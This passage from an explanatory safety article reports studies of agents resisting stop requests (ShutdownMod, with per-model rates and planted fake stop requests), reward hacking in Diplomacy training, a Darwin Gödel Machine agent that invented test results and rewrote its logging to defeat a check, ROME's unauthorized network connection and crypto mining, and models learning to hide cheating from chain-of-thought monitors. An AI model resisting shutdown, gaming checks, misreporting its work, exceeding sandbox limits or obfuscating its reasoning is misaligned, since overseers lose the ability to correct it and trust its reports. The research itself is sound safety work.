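In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The middle number was small only because the untrained agent often attempted forbidden moves. After it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples from it would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the team estimated at least a year. Building a classifier therefore takes much more human time when the agent already avoids the dangerous behaviour, unless the developers can provoke that behaviour deliberately.

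Later methods in robotics also learn from interventions. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), one method, RLIF, treats the start of a human takeover as a negative reward, and others store the person's corrections as training examples. Most still rely on the operator to decide when to step in. In *UniIntervene++*, a second agent that learns alongside the robot's policy makes that decision, with human takeover as a backstop. A supervisor that keeps learning might avoid the Road Runner problem of a fixed classifier, but it also gives developers another changing component to check.

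### Assumptions that fail for language-model agents

The proofs assume that the agent visits a finite set of situations again and again and keeps a table with an entry for each action in each situation. An agent that writes software for hours almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. It stores what it learns in shared parameters, so an update from one rollout affects its behaviour in others. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work and expected that the networks might overfit to the situations that interruptions push them into.

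The learning method also differs, because the bicycle sellers were trained with the group-average method, a type of *policy search*, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. In the bicycle example, four bargains earned 20, 40, 0 and 20, and the seller got the 40 by inventing a rival buyer. If an operator cuts off that bargain and the software records a zero, the average drops to 10 and the scores become +10, −10, −10 and +10. Training then discourages the lie, but it would discourage honest bargaining just as much if the operator had cut the conversation short to restart a server.

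Discarding the interrupted bargain leaves rewards of 20, 0 and 20, and scores of about +6.7, −13.3 and +6.7. The lie goes unpunished, and the other bargains' scores still differ from what they would have been without the interruption. Developers who discard rollouts flagged by a monitor also introduce the bias described above, because the flags depend on what the agent did. If the monitor catches nine lies out of ten, the update includes only the undetected lie, which has a high reward.

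Long tasks also undermine the human veto. Saunders and colleagues chose dangers that blocking one action could avert, while an agent on a computer can do harm through many steps that each look routine. Their overseer needed less than a second per frame, but judging a page of code takes longer, and reviewers of today's agents see only a selection of the records. The remedy for independent learners also depends on a signal that covers every affected agent. If supposedly isolated copies are exchanging messages, as in OpenAI's training runs, developers may not know which copies an interruption has influenced.

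Unlike the agents in these papers, language models have also been trained on human text about shutdown before RL begins. A request to stop often reaches them as text, which can conflict with their other instructions. A model may therefore keep working after being told to stop, even if it was never interrupted during training.

### Whether language models stop when told to

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by replaying recordings of agents at work, inserting a request to stop, and noting whether the model stopped or tried to continue. Seven models faced six requests at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, two sets of programming and command-line tasks, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and an AI assistant. The models could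 check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results by model. Its middle column comes from earlier, smaller runs in which the models had no way to verify the request. For the last column, the team planted a fake request, which the model should have ignored, in a file or database result that the model read while working.

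| Model (developer) | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check available | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
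| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance is therefore caution about who is asking. Fable 5 continued in 23 per cent of the runs without a signature check, but it also ignored all but one of the fake stop requests. Gemini nearly always stopped, including for most of the fake requests. A low refusal rate does not make a model safe to run if anyone who can edit a file can halt it.

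On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation, so doubt about the sender does not explain all of them. In one test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because its finished repair was still "unsubmitted". In 77 per cent of the failures in runs without a signature check, the model continued the task without refusing or asking for more time. A monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed these cases.

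Researchers disagree about what such behaviour reveals. In an earlier experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, which Biyani and colleagues cite, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. Models may do this because they value their own survival, or because they have two conflicting instructions, to finish and to stop, and sometimes put the wrong one first. The new results fit the second interpretation better. The request that said the task itself had been cancelled produced the fewest failures on all three sets of recordings, as one would expect if models continued in order to finish the task. A warning about the computing budget, which also told the model to stop, led Kimi to write that it had to apply its fix quickly "before running out of budget".

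That explanation is only partly reassuring. The theoretical argument for expecting resistance does not depend on a survival instinct, since being stopped interferes with almost any goal, and RL on long tasks rewards models for finishing. The models' stated reasons are also weak evidence of motive. Another model sorted them into categories, and in about half of the failures on SWE-bench the models gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in the models' instructions, so their results do not rule out resistance based on goals acquired in training. Other motives may matter when several agents work together. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, possibly in imitation of human protectiveness.

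These rates need careful interpretation because they come from finished models answering replayed conversations, not from agents in training, and the software blocked any commands the models issued. The models may also have recognized that they were being tested. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. Their average scores were 0.95 or higher for the benchmark transcripts, 0.79 for SWE-chat and 0.81 for real use, so the SWE-chat results are probably the better guide to ordinary behaviour.

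Developers can halt the computers running a training run without asking the model, so a refusal matters most where stopping depends on the agent's cooperation. It is harder to protect against an agent that influences whether anyone tries to stop it. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test would count a model as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. Adam's car would also pass, because it brakes whenever he tells it to, even though Bob's car has made him afraid to try.

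## What logs revealed in three experiments: Diplomacy agents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and ROME

People seldom watch agents as they train, and mostly find out what happened from *logs*, the records kept by the training software and the surrounding computers. This section describes what people found this way in three experiments and what they did about it. In the first, a language model learned to play Diplomacy. In the second, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent repeatedly rewrote its own program. In the third, the training of a model called ROME triggered security alarms at Alibaba's cloud-computing business.

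### What a useful log holds

Suppose a reviewer suspects that the bicycle seller invents rival buyers. The seller's messages will show that it mentioned a rival buyer, but the reviewer needs other records to learn whether the claim was false, when the habit started and whether training encouraged it.

| Record | What a reviewer can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning | What the seller told the buyer, and what it wrote beforehand |
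| Actions and their results | Whether the seller had received any other offer |
| Reward | Whether training made the behaviour more or less likely |
| Checkpoint | Which version of the parameters produced it, and so roughly when it began |
| Code version | Which tools, instructions and scoring program were in use |
| Network traffic | Which other computers the agent contacted |

Every log entry also needs a timestamp and a label identifying its agent and rollout. Without labels, a record of network traffic may show only that some program on a server contacted an outside address. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes software that can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, so an unlabeled connection would have many possible sources.

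The same report shows why the log needs a separate entry for the checkpoint. ROME's training software generates rollouts on some processors while it updates the parameters on others. Finished rollouts wait in a queue, so the model may have been updated several times before the software uses them. The designers set a maximum gap between versions, and the software discards rollouts that exceed it. If the limit is two versions, a rollout begun under version 40 can contribute to the update of version 42 but not of version 43. A discarded rollout never affects the parameters, but the agent's actions in it still happened, so a safety log has to include it.

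### From 6,400 games to a list of hypotheses

Yan and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment produced unusually full records. The trained model was Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. Each game lasted ten phases, with up to 40 turns per phase. The model had tools for sending messages, submitting orders, keeping a private diary and ending a phase. Each game's log recorded every tool call and its result, the model's reasoning and all changes to the board.

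Only one of the two runs improved the model's play. Together, the runs produced 6,400 games, or about 320 million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly eight working years to read them all. The researchers therefore tried two ways of using software to read the games and generate *hypotheses*, short statements of how the model's behaviour changed during training.

One method used a language model to condense each game from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000. The model then condensed the summaries of 36 games from the same training round into a single summary of 10,000 tokens, each standing for about 180 tokens of play. A stronger model read 50 of these round summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses.

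The other way used a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). When a language model processes text, it represents each token internally as a list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning. An SAE is a small neural network that converts the list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. In its basic form the calculation is

*z = ReLU(Wx + b)*

where *x* is the original list, *z* is the longer one, *W* and *b* are numbers the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training rewards the SAE for a *z* from which it can reconstruct *x*, and penalizes large totals in *z*, so the SAE learns to describe each token with a few entries. These entries are called *features*, and many of them respond to something a person can recognize, such as mentions of Napoleon.

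Yan and colleagues gave the text of the games to Gemma, a separate model from Google, and used a published SAE with about 262,000 features to read Gemma's activations. They did not apply the SAE to Qwen, the model they were training. Anyone who has the log can therefore use the method, even without access to Qwen's parameters. However, the method describes only what Qwen wrote, since Gemma's activations contain nothing about what happened inside Qwen.

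The analysis used 900 games from the successful run. The software split them into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens and recorded up to 100 of the strongest features for each token, which produced about 6 billion values. It then kept only the values for the model's own output, reduced each feature to one number per game (such as its average or maximum), and checked whether that number rose or fell over the 25 rounds.

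A language model then described what the passages that activated a feature had in common and rated the feature from 1 to 5 for interest and coherence. The researchers often learned little from a single feature, even when its description was correct. Their new method, *Meta-Autointerp*, drops features rated below 3 for interest and has a language model group the rest by the contexts and behaviour they capture. One group combined four features related to Napoleon. Two of them, for "empire" and "royal titles", rose sharply together in round 13, when the model was adopting an emperor's manner in its diplomacy.

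### Plausible findings that did not help

The summaries showed strategy over whole games, such as alliances against Germany, more aggressive diplomacy and fewer mistakes with tools. The features showed habits of wording that the summaries mostly left out, including the imperial role-play, ultimatums, mid-thought corrections, switches into foreign languages and degenerate output, meaning text that breaks down. The training had no divergence penalty, and the researchers did not test whether one would have prevented the language switching.

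The researchers also found reward hacking. One feature responded to duplicate messages, which made sense because each message earned 0.02 points, so fifty repeats were worth as much as capturing a supply centre. When they read through these games by hand, they noticed that the model had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A keyword search confirmed both behaviours.

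Yan and colleagues describe the diary entries as reward hacking that spilled over into a similar, unrewarded action. Games with many duplicate messages may also have scored well, leading the update to reinforce everything in those games, including the diary entries. The researchers did not test any cause. A reviewer who searches a log only for actions that the reward formula rewards would miss behavior like this.

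The researchers first asked three experts on Diplomacy-playing language models whether each hypothesis was helpful and easy for them to apply to new examples. In a separate test, the researchers gave three language models two 250-token passages, one from the first five rounds and one from the last five, and asked which came earlier, both with and without a hypothesis to guide them. A hypothesis passed if it raised the models' accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

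| Source of the hypotheses | Experts found helpful | Experts found easy to apply | Passed the test with model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |
| Groups made by Meta-Autointerp | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but those hypotheses did worst in the test, partly because they describe strategy across a whole game, which a short passage rarely shows.

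The grouped features' 90 per cent pass rate is also easier to achieve than it sounds. The researchers chose one passage in each pair because the feature was active in it, and drew the other at random. A judge told that imperial titles became more common could pick the passage with the titles. The test therefore shows mainly that the judges could recognize the behaviour, and the evidence that it became more common comes from the earlier correlations. When the researchers repeated the comparison with both passages drawn at random, the average gain was similar, at 7 to 8 percentage points, but they needed more samples to measure it reliably.

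The hypotheses helped human readers less. In a second study, 32 volunteers tried to tell early passages from late ones, again with and without a hypothesis. The hypothesis that the model had started to divide the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, and the one about imperial role-play raised it by 35. The hypothesis about foreign languages had raised the model judges' accuracy by 34 points but lowered the volunteers' by 28. Several of the pairs the volunteers saw contained no foreign language, so the hint misled them. Only one hypothesis from the summaries, about the growing focus on Germany, helped the volunteers. The study collected 277 responses on 18 hypotheses, about 15 for each, so the individual figures are rough.

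The researchers also added ten of the grouped hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, an increase they report as statistically significant (p = 0.006). They describe ten games with the added instructions and ten without, but their test statistic fits 20 games of each kind. With ten of each, the p-value would be slightly above 0.05 if their margins are standard deviations, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears that the hypotheses describe good play.

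The comparison between the two runs is more relevant to pausing. Their rewards were indistinguishable until round 9, after which one model kept improving and the other stopped. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 20 features to tell which run a game came from. From round 6, three rounds before the rewards diverged, its AUC was at least 0.8. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random game from one run above a random game from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Nearly all of the signal came from one feature, which tracked whether the model correctly used the tool for ending a phase. The model that stopped improving never learned to use that tool correctly.

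An engineer who had known this in round 6 could have stopped the run and saved the money spent on the rest of it. But the classifier needed games from both runs, and a developer in the middle of a single run has no failed run to compare it with. Once someone knows what to look for, a simple count of correct calls to that tool would probably work just as well. Yan and colleagues did the whole analysis after training and left live monitoring for future work.

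### The Darwin Gödel Machine's family tree

A log of messages and actions is not enough when an agent can change the program it runs on. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Proving this is impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin version makes a change and then tests it.

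The system does not run RL, and the parameters of its language models never change. What changes is the code around the model: its tools, its instructions and the order in which it works. The process starts from one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
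2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and gives it more tasks if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the software discards it.

The main experiments repeated this for 80 rounds, and a run on one benchmark took about two weeks. On SWE-bench Verified, one of the task sets used in the *ShutdownMod* tests, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The winning agents had acquired more precise editing tools and had begun making several attempts and choosing the best.

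Some of the best agent's lead may be luck, because it was the highest scorer out of dozens, but other tests suggest that most of the gain was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench experiment scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although it had never been tested on Polyglot during its development. When the researchers replaced its language model with a newer one, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent with the same new model.

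All agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access. The researchers monitored scores and code changes, but no one approved each change individually. The archive recorded each agent's parent and the exact edits that produced the agent. A reviewer who finds something wrong in an agent can trace it back to the version where it first appeared and restart from that version's parent. In a training run, a reviewer can return only to saved checkpoints, and comparing two sets of parameters does not give a readable account of what changed.

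The logs were useful when the researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to work on a fault in its own language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After very long exchanges, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed, with their names and the total running time, when no test had run. Anyone who read only the model's account would have believed it, but the log of actual tool calls contained no matching call.

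Zhang and colleagues ran the system for another 150 rounds, this time scoring agents from 0 to 2 on how well they avoided such inventions. To detect them, the software added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The agents were told to leave the markers alone, and the researchers hid the checking program from them.

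Agent 96 scored 1.67 with genuine improvements, such as removing invented results from its output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent, but it still had the fault. The record of its last edit showed that it had altered its own logging, against instructions, so that the check could no longer detect anything. The researchers call this objective hacking, the equivalent of reward hacking in a system without RL. They found it more often when agents could see the checking program, but hiding the program did not prevent it.

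The check failed because the agent could edit the code that produced the evidence. The record of edits was kept by the surrounding software, which the agent could not change, so it survived and showed the problem. A person still had to read the record, because the automatic selection rule favours high scores, which made agent 114 an excellent parent for further agents.

Zhang and colleagues also write that they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, which is compatible with this case because it did no damage outside the experiment. They acknowledge that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complicated for people to follow, and then even a complete family tree would be of limited use.

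Other systems let the agent change more. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. The log for such an agent has to show which code version was running at each action, not just one version per rollout.

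### ROME and the firewall alerts

ROME is a language model for multi-step work on computers. A team affiliated with Alibaba built it on one of the company's Qwen models and trained it on more than a million rollouts. Each task ran in its own sandbox, and the sandbox software could restrict each agent's network access separately.

*Let It Flow* recounts that early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining, which uses processors to earn digital money. The team met urgently and first suspected an ordinary cause, such as wrong network settings or an outside break-in. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs.

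The team then compared the times of the alerts with its system records and rollouts. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular rollouts in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. In the most serious case, the agent opened an unauthorized connection that could have given someone outside a way into the system. It also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither the task instructions nor the tasks called for any of this.

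The team remarks that the first sign came from security equipment rather than from training curves. Average reward curves can't show this kind of behaviour unless it affects the score. The firewall's records did not show which agent was responsible, or even that an agent was involved. The two sets of records pointed to the model only when they were matched by timestamp.

News coverage in March 2026 went further than the paper. Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), could suggest an escape, but the team does not report that the model copied itself anywhere. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) states that ROME "was stopped", but the team does not mention a stop in its account of the incident. The behaviour recurred over several runs, which suggests that training continued for some time after the first alert.

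Some readers doubt that the model acted on its own initiative. In *sfv's shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter proposed that the agent had installed a malicious software package. The commenter argued that the outside connection would have been almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an attacker who wanted to get in and mine cryptocurrency. Another commenter thought that the agent had treated the sandbox as an obstacle and was trying to get more resources for its task.

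The team's evidence does not settle this. Matching timestamps and tool calls started by the agent show that its actions led to the traffic. But they would look much the same if the agent had unknowingly installed a contaminated package, since it would also have done that through a tool call. The exact commands, the list of installed packages and the address at the other end of the connection could decide the question, but the team's account includes none of them. Its description of the agent "proactively" starting the steps suggests that the team saw more direct evidence in the logs, but outsiders cannot check that.

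The team also attributes the behaviour to RL, calling it a side effect of tool use under optimization. If that is right, such episodes should have become more frequent over successive checkpoints, or at least have earned above-average rewards. A log linking each rollout to its checkpoint and reward would make both easy to check. The published account gives no rates, rewards or dates, so it supports the claim that the behaviour occurred during RL, but not the claim that RL caused it.

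In response to the incident, the team pooled its logs and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three categories: harmful actions, failure to stay within set limits, and a lack of honesty or traceability. The last category includes manipulating logs, as agent 114 had done. The team then built tasks with hidden hazards, such as a routine coding job that nudges the agent towards altering protected system files. For each task, it produced an example rollout that completes the job safely, for later supervised training and RL. The account does not report how often ROME misbehaved before and after this, or explain why the sandbox limits had let the traffic through.

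### Who read the records, and when

The three teams had different reasons for opening their logs, and this affected how quickly they could respond.

| | Diplomacy | Darwin Gödel Machine | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the log | Researchers, with the help of other models | Researchers (the agents also read their own test logs) | A firewall, then the research team |
| How long after the event | After both runs had ended | Not reported | Alerts apparently within hours; the link to the agent only after repeated violations |
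| Effect on training | None | None reported for agent 114; the researchers kept the checking program hidden | New safety examples for later training |

Only the firewall worked as an alarm. It could apply a fixed rule, since training servers have no legitimate reason to mine cryptocurrency, and the rule required no understanding of the agent. No comparable rule would have caught the duplicate diary entries, which were harmless and permitted. The Diplomacy researchers found those entries because they had time to read and an SAE feature had already led them to the right games.

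The firewall was also outside the agents' control, as was the record of edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In both cases the agent's own output would have been poor evidence. Agent 114's log appeared to show no problems, and the ROME team saw no warning in the training curves. A developer who wants to rely on logs therefore needs at least one record that the agents cannot write to and whose entries can be matched with the rollouts.

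Even the fastest of these discoveries may have come too late to keep the behaviour out of the model. A firewall can block a connection immediately, but the ROME team identified the responsible rollouts only after violations in several runs. By then, any of those rollouts that had completed its task and scored well would have passed through the queue and been used to update the model's parameters, unless the software had discarded it as too old.

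## Monitoring a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning

A rule as simple as the one Alibaba's firewall applied would miss most cheating on a task. When an agent passes a test by a trick, or does badly on purpose, its actions can look like ordinary work or an honest mistake. The chain of thought sometimes shows what the agent intended, because models often write down what they are about to do.

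In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment on this, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model with RL on coding tasks, and it learned to exploit flaws in the programs that scored its work. The monitor was a less capable language model with written instructions but no special training. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, cite the experiment as evidence that models often write openly about exploiting their reward, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a monitor with access to the reasoning can catch more misbehaviour than one that sees only actions. (Baker is a senior author of that paper too.)

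Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring the chain of thought works. The first is that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer design, which passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes it as text and reads it back. Any long enough series of steps therefore has to go through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even on easier tasks that don't require it, though training can remove this habit more easily. Even on hard tasks, only some of the reasoning is guaranteed to appear in the text, and the incriminating part may be missing or impossible for people to understand.

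### When the verdict becomes part of the reward

A developer whose monitor finds cheating will want to penalize it. Suppose four bicycle bargains earn the seller 20, 40, 40 and 20 points. The seller invented a rival buyer in both 40-point bargains but wrote down its plan to lie in only one. The table shows how strongly the update favours each bargain under the group-average method.

| | Two honest bargains | Lie, plan written down | Lie, plan not written down |
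|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −10 each | +10 | +10 |
| Monitor reads the reasoning, flagged bargain earns 0 | 0 each | −20 | +20 |
| Check compares messages with real offers, both lies earn 0 | +10 each | −10 | −10 |

With the reasoning monitor in the reward, the update favours the silent lie twice as strongly as it did with no penalty at all.

Baker and colleagues saw this kind of effect in practice. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model kept cheating but revealed it less often in its reasoning. Researchers call this *obfuscation*. The model could have done this without intending to deceive anyone, just as the Road Runner agent could when it found a way of dying that the classifier missed.

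Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, produced an extreme case of obfuscation in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it to write short programs that passed the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning, then used hidden tests to check which programs really worked. At the checkpoint they studied, 86.3 per cent of the programs cheated on the tests. The monitor flagged 1.4 per cent of these and 2.9 per cent of the others, so it was about twice as likely to flag a program that didn't cheat. The researchers picked this checkpoint because it cheated and concealed so often, so the results show how far obfuscation can go but don't indicate how common it is.

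They then tried to repair the model without telling it what any monitor looked for. For each problem the model writes a group of solutions, each with its own reasoning. A piece of reasoning earns more reward if it makes its own answer much likelier than the group's reasoning does on average:

*reward = (1 ÷ length of the answer) × ln(probability of the answer after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that answer after each reasoning in the group)*

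Say an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, and the logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.3 is about 0.98. Vague reasoning that fits all the answers equally well gets a reward of zero. Because a private code could also earn this reward, the researchers limited how much the model could change the answer it gives after a particular piece of reasoning.

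| Model | Programs that cheated | Programs that worked | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired, without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit in place, undetected cheats fell from about 850 to about 170 out of 1,000 programs. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less, because the training moved it towards reasoning that already led to correct code. The monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the remaining cheats. Anwar and colleagues tested only models whose reasoning they had deliberately made worse, or ordinary models with small changes, so nobody knows whether the repair would work on a stronger agent that had learned to hide things by itself.

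### Should graders see the reasoning?

If developers only observe what the monitor finds, the model's reasoning stays more informative, but training continues to reinforce any cheat that scores well. If they penalize what the monitor finds, the model may keep cheating while its reasoning no longer reveals it.

RL reinforces whatever reasoning helps the model reach a rewarded answer. The case for leaving that reasoning ungraded is that the model then gains nothing by making it look good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a private space in which the model can think without punishment. A monitor that doesn't affect the reward can also reveal faults that the developers had not thought to look for, and they can then correct the task or the scoring program.

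Developers can correct a model without grading its thoughts by penalizing misconduct in its actions. In the bicycle example, a check against the log of real offers catches both lies, whatever the seller wrote beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the company's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. It also describes a test in which OpenAI planted a forbidden target beside extremely hard hacking exercises. At maximum reasoning effort, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI did not train Astra on this test, so the result is some evidence that the penalties carried over to a new situation. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the test covered only two kinds of planted target.

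This remedy works only for misconduct that is recognizable from the actions, and it may affect the reasoning too. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training one can change the other. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hadida and colleagues in which supervising only the outputs led to obfuscated reasoning, even on tasks the model had not seen in training. Korbak and colleagues describe a slower process in which developers read the reasoning to find exploitable tasks and then fix those tasks, so the cheats that survive from one training run to the next tend to be those that don't appear in the reasoning.

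Obfuscation can arise even without RL. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels trained a customer-service model on invented documents that first taught it to conceal product defects, then described a monitor and said the model would be shut down if the monitor caught it. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment, the monitor caught only 39.5 per cent of the false denials, although no grader had scored the model's reasoning. The repair training raised the detection rate to 93.1 per cent, and the model denied fewer defects.

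Korbak and colleagues don't want an absolute ban on supervising reasoning, because supervision might teach models to reason more safely or help with tasks whose results are hard to check. They think a large gain in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. Their position is reasonable, but it requires developers to measure that loss, which is harder when a model has learned to hide something.

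### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's policy is not to grade reasoning during RL. In May 2026 the company disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had broken this policy by mistake. A new automated system had found the error in training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, all of which had already been released. OpenAI kept the policy after finding no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

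Staff at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read a draft of OpenAI's investigation and published an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The graders were language models that read rollouts and gave scores that counted towards the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of rollouts. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference in their scores. Its measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. As a further check, the company reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking.

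Redwood's reviewer concluded that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of their extra concern from the accident. The rest comes from the limited sensitivity of the tests. For example, if two graders that never see the reasoning disagreed 3 per cent of the time because their instructions differed, the comparison could fail to detect that seeing the reasoning had changed 1 per cent of a grader's scores.

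The review also describes a more worrying possibility, in which a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected rollouts and the grader marked down only those. That is about 15 rollouts in a million (the review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). In a very large run, this might still teach the model never to mention the subject, without changing its average monitorability score. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3 per cent that the accident had taught the models to leave out something of this kind. A monitor would probably still catch such a model planning a harmful action, but the developers would have lost an early warning about its goals.

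OpenAI added information to its post that answered the reviewer's most important questions. It did not publish the scale of its RL, which is commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot estimate the total pressure on the reasoning. A reader who suspected the company of selecting its evidence would still have reason to doubt the conclusion.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error that affected the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function. An earlier error exposed a smaller number during the training of Opus 4.6. Neither company's percentage measures how much the reasoning changed the rewards. Both companies' mistakes went unnoticed through the training of several models, which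 shows that a rule against grading reasoning needs an automatic check.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI published its measure, a set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments, in December 2025. An agent performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the agent did, and OpenAI compares the monitor's answer with the known facts. In some evaluations, the task includes a hint, and the monitor judges whether it influenced the agent's answer. In others, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor identifies which steps the agent took. In a third type, the monitor answers a question about a property of the result that a program can check, such as reward hacking.

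The score, called g-mean², is in its basic form

*recall × (1 − false-positive rate)*

A monitor scores zero if it flags everything or nothing, but a higher-scoring monitor isn't necessarily more useful. In Anwar and colleagues' figures, the repair without the limit scores about 0.44 and the repair with it about 0.36, but the first has a false-positive rate five times as high. A company with few reviewers might well prefer the repair with the limit.

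OpenAI found that, in almost every setting, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that thinks for longer can therefore match a larger one that thinks briefly and be easier to monitor, but it uses more compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax". Asking the agent afterwards whether it had done anything "sketchy" also helped, mostly because the reasoning it wrote before replying revealed more than the reply itself.

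In two of OpenAI's largest RL runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. The company pointed out that these were only two runs and that larger-scale RL might still reduce monitorability.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Less than nine months later, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability, which its *Safety overview* (2026) lists among the main safety findings for Astra's release. Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Monitors that could see the entire rollout also generally did worse on Astra.

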